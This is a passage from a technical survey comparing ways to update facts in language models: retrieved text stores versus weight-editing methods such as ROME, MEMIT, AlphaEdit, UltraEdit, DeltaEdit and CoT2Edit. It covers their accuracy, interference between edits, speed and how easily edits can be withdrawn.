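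The specialized editors did far worse. On Llama-2-7B, ROME, its corrected version and MEMIT broke the model within the first few hundred edits. WISE kept up with retrieval for fewer than 500 edits, and within 10,000 its accuracy had fallen back to the base model's. MEMIT avoided the collapse when it made all 10,000 edits in one batch, but the edited model was still less accurate than the base model.

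Of these methods, only WISE adds parameters, and Thede and colleagues did not test a store with one entry per edit. HoReN was tested on the same dataset with up to 3,000 edits, where its generality was about 75%. The models differ, and the scoring probably does too, so these results are weak evidence that storing text would beat HoReN in a direct comparison.

Retrieval failed in two ways. Accuracy on rephrasings of older questions fell as new batches arrived, because there were more candidates for the two places in the prompt. Retrieval also barely improved accuracy on two-step questions. For example, the dataset contains the facts that podcasts take their name from the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod. A question about who makes the product that podcasts are named after doesn't mention the iPod, so the retriever is unlikely to find the second fact. It found both facts for only about 10%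 of such questions, and the models rarely combined them when it did.

### Does the model believe what it reads?

Storing text can lead to selection errors, as can SCEN, RASE and HoReN. With text, a model may also read the right sentence and still give the answer it learned in training.

*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) tries to train this habit away. Its method, CoT2Edit, first shows the model about 2,000 examples, written by a larger model, of reasoning step by step from an edited fact to an answer. It then uses reinforcement learning on about 10,000 generated examples to reward correct answers in the right format. After this one-time training, the facts stay in an external store, and the system retrieves the one most similar to each question.

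An experiment without the training suggests how much depends on it. Each cell shows reliability, generality and locality on zsRE.

| Model | Retrieval without training | CoT2Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59 / 54 / 100 | 93 / 92 / 73 |
| Falcon3-10B | 61 / 57 / 100 | 98 / 96 / 83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64 / 60 / 100 | 98 / 97 / 86 |

The retriever should almost always find the fact for an edited question, so most of the failures without training probably come from how the model uses the text. In some cases, the model may only have failed to follow the required answer format. In WikiBigEdit, models without that training answered at least 95% of the edited questions correctly, but that test was easier because the store held the exact question with its answer, which a model could copy, and the facts were real instead of invented to contradict what the model had learned.

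Training reduced locality from 100% to between 73% and 86%. The system supplies the nearest fact even when none is relevant, and a model trained to rely on the supplied fact will sometimes use it wrongly. A relevance check like SCR's might prevent some of these errors.

CoT2Edit also reached 92% on multi-step questions from MQuAKE with Llama-3-8B. That result doesn't solve the problem found in WikiBigEdit, because the paper defines the score with all the supporting facts already given to the model, so it doesn't test whether the model can find the facts before reasoning from them.

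Retrieval makes prompts longer, but this matters little in long conversations. It at most doubled the time for a forward pass in the WikiBigEdit test, where the questions were very short. A stored pair averages 14 tokens, so two pairs can easily be longer than the question. The same two pairs would add little more than 1% to the length of a conversation that already contains 2,000 tokens.

The timings for CoT2Edit support the same conclusion. On Llama-3-8B, an answer took 1.55 seconds with ROME, 1.60 with AlphaEdit and 1.93 with CoT2Edit. LTE, an earlier method that trains a model to use retrieved edits without writing out its reasoning, also took 1.60 seconds, so most of CoT2Edit's extra time comes from the reasoning.

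### How edits disturb each other in shared weights

An editor that changes existing weights leaves the model the same size after any number of edits, but all the edits alter the same matrices. *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the resulting disturbance builds up.

A ROME-style edit adds a correction r to the layer's output, multiplied by a share s(u) that depends on the input u. After n edits, the output is

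u·V + s₁(u)r₁ + s₂(u)r₂ + … + sₙ(u)rₙ

For the Namibia question, only the Namibia edit should contribute. Everything that the other edits add is noise. For edit e, whose own question gives the input uₑ, Cao and colleagues measure it as

noiseₑ = |s₁(uₑ)r₁ + … + sₙ(uₑ)rₙ|² − |sₑ(uₑ)rₑ|²

Multiplying out the first square gives a term sᵢ(uₑ)sⱼ(uₑ)(rᵢ·rⱼ) for every pair of edits, so the noise is large when edits respond to questions they weren't made for and their corrections point in similar directions.

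Suppose 1,000 other edits each add a 0.02 share of their correction when the model is asked the Namibia question, and every correction has length 1. The sum of these additions has a length of about 0.63 if the corrections are all perpendicular to one another, and 20 if they all point the same way. The first sum is smaller than the Namibia edit's own correction, while the second is much larger.

In experiments with GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B, the share of working edits fell as the noise grew, and sharply once the noise passed a certain level. AlphaEdit's edits responded to the wrong questions much less than MEMIT's, which helps explain why AlphaEdit keeps working longer. Neither editor controls the direction of the corrections.

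Cao and colleagues' editor, DeltaEdit, trains a new correction to be nearly perpendicular to the main directions of the old ones when earlier edits already affect the new question unusually strongly. After 3,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, the new answer was the model's top prediction for 94% of the edits, compared with 77% for AlphaEdit and 0% for MEMIT. On zsRE, DeltaEdit and AlphaEdit both scored about 95%. CounterFact's corrections overlap more because they often replace one answer with another of the same kind, such as changing someone's native language from English to Russian.

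A vector in Llama-3-8B's hidden space has 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 corrections in a layer can be mutually perpendicular. In runs with more corrections than that, DeltaEdit can slow the growth of noise but not stop it.

### AlphaEdit and UltraEdit

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tries to make s(u) zero for everything the model should keep. It runs the base model on 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and records the vectors that reach the matrix to be edited. These vectors have almost no component along some directions, called the null space. AlphaEdit projects every weight change onto those directions, so the change has almost no effect on the recorded inputs. A second term in its objective penalizes disturbing earlier edits.

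In the earlier ROME example, the edited question had the vector (2, 1) and another question had (2, 0). If all the recorded vectors have 0 as their second entry, AlphaEdit restricts the edit to that entry, so the edited question still gets its full correction and the other question gets none.

The protection covers only inputs that resemble the recorded ones, as with T-Patcher's saved queries. After 2,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on edited facts and 94.2% on rephrasings. But its score on similar facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. These figures come from a lenient test, in which an answer counts as correct if it is more likely than the rival answer.

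*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reports that the main experiments in *AlphaEdit* use 2,000 edits and that its longest run has 3,000. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the main scores and then continued to 10,000 edits. Performance held steady through 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Long runs of edits also made the models worse at general tasks and changed which requests they refused. The method's advantage did not carry over evenly to newer models.

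*UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has gone much further. It computes each weight change in a single step. For every edit in a batch of 100, it records the layer's input vector and the gradient, which gives the direction in which the layer's output should move. It rescales both using a running mean and standard deviation over all edits so far, then solves for a small weight change that produces the desired movements as closely as possible. It keeps only these running statistics, so its memory use doesn't grow as edits accumulate.

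The rescaling is essential. Reliability over 20,000 zsRE edits averaged 84% across three models. It fell to 36% without the rescaling and to 1% when the averages stopped updating.

| Edits (UltraEdit on Llama-3-8B-Instruct) | Reliability | Generality | Accuracy on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 from zsRE | 88% | 85% | 47% |
| 500,000 from WikiBigEdit | 69% | 64% | 52% |
| 2 million from UltraEditBench | 83% | 79% | 78% |

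For the run with two million edits, Gu and colleagues used a dataset they built from Wikidata facts. The run shows that changed weights can hold far more edits than AlphaEdit's results suggest. They tested the model's general abilities only up to 20,000 edits, where four benchmarks showed almost no damage, so the effect of two million edits on those abilities is unknown.

UltraEdit scores 69% and 64% on WikiBigEdit, much closer to what Thede and colleagues got with a merged LoRA adapter (65% and 60%) than with retrieved text (99% and 86%). The two studies may score answers differently, and one averages over batches, but the gap between UltraEdit and retrieval is large.

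### Which conditions favor which option?

The number of edits affects accuracy more than storage. A text store for two million short facts would need about 3 GB, nearly all of it for embeddings, while storing the same facts with five patches per edit on Llama-2-7B would need 164 GB. HoReN's vectors would fit on an ordinary disk. For a few hundred edits, almost any of the better methods works well enough. With the roughly 500,000 edits of WikiBigEdit, retrieved text was more accurate than LoRA fine-tuning or UltraEdit.

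Storing text suits facts that change often. The changes in WikiBigEdit averaged about 3,350 a day. At the speeds measured on Llama-2-7B, WISE would need almost 20 hours to make one day's edits, and GRACE would need four. An operator can replace a stored sentence at once and include its date. If the retriever returns sentences naming both an old champion and a new one, the dates let the model choose between them.

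Changing the weights is the worst choice if edits may have to be withdrawn. UltraEdit computes one weight change for 100 edits together, so no part of the change belongs to a single edit. The operator could save each batch's change and subtract it later, but the method would then lose the advantage of needing no separate storage. Text is the easiest to withdraw, followed by added parameters with a separate entry for each edit.

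When responses must be fast, changing the weights or adding neurons works better than storing text. T-Patcher slowed inference by only 5% after 10,000 edits, and UltraEdit adds no computation during inference. The advantage is greatest for small models with short inputs. For a fact-checker like BERT-base, the encoder that searches the stored text would take longer to run than the model. For a large chat model with long conversations, the difference is minor unless the system adds a relevance check or written reasoning.

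An operator who uses a model through a provider's interface has no access to the weights, so they can't add a patch, load an expert, change a matrix or train the model as CoT2Edit does. They can only put the new knowledge in the prompt as text, and the results then depend on how well the provider's model uses that text.
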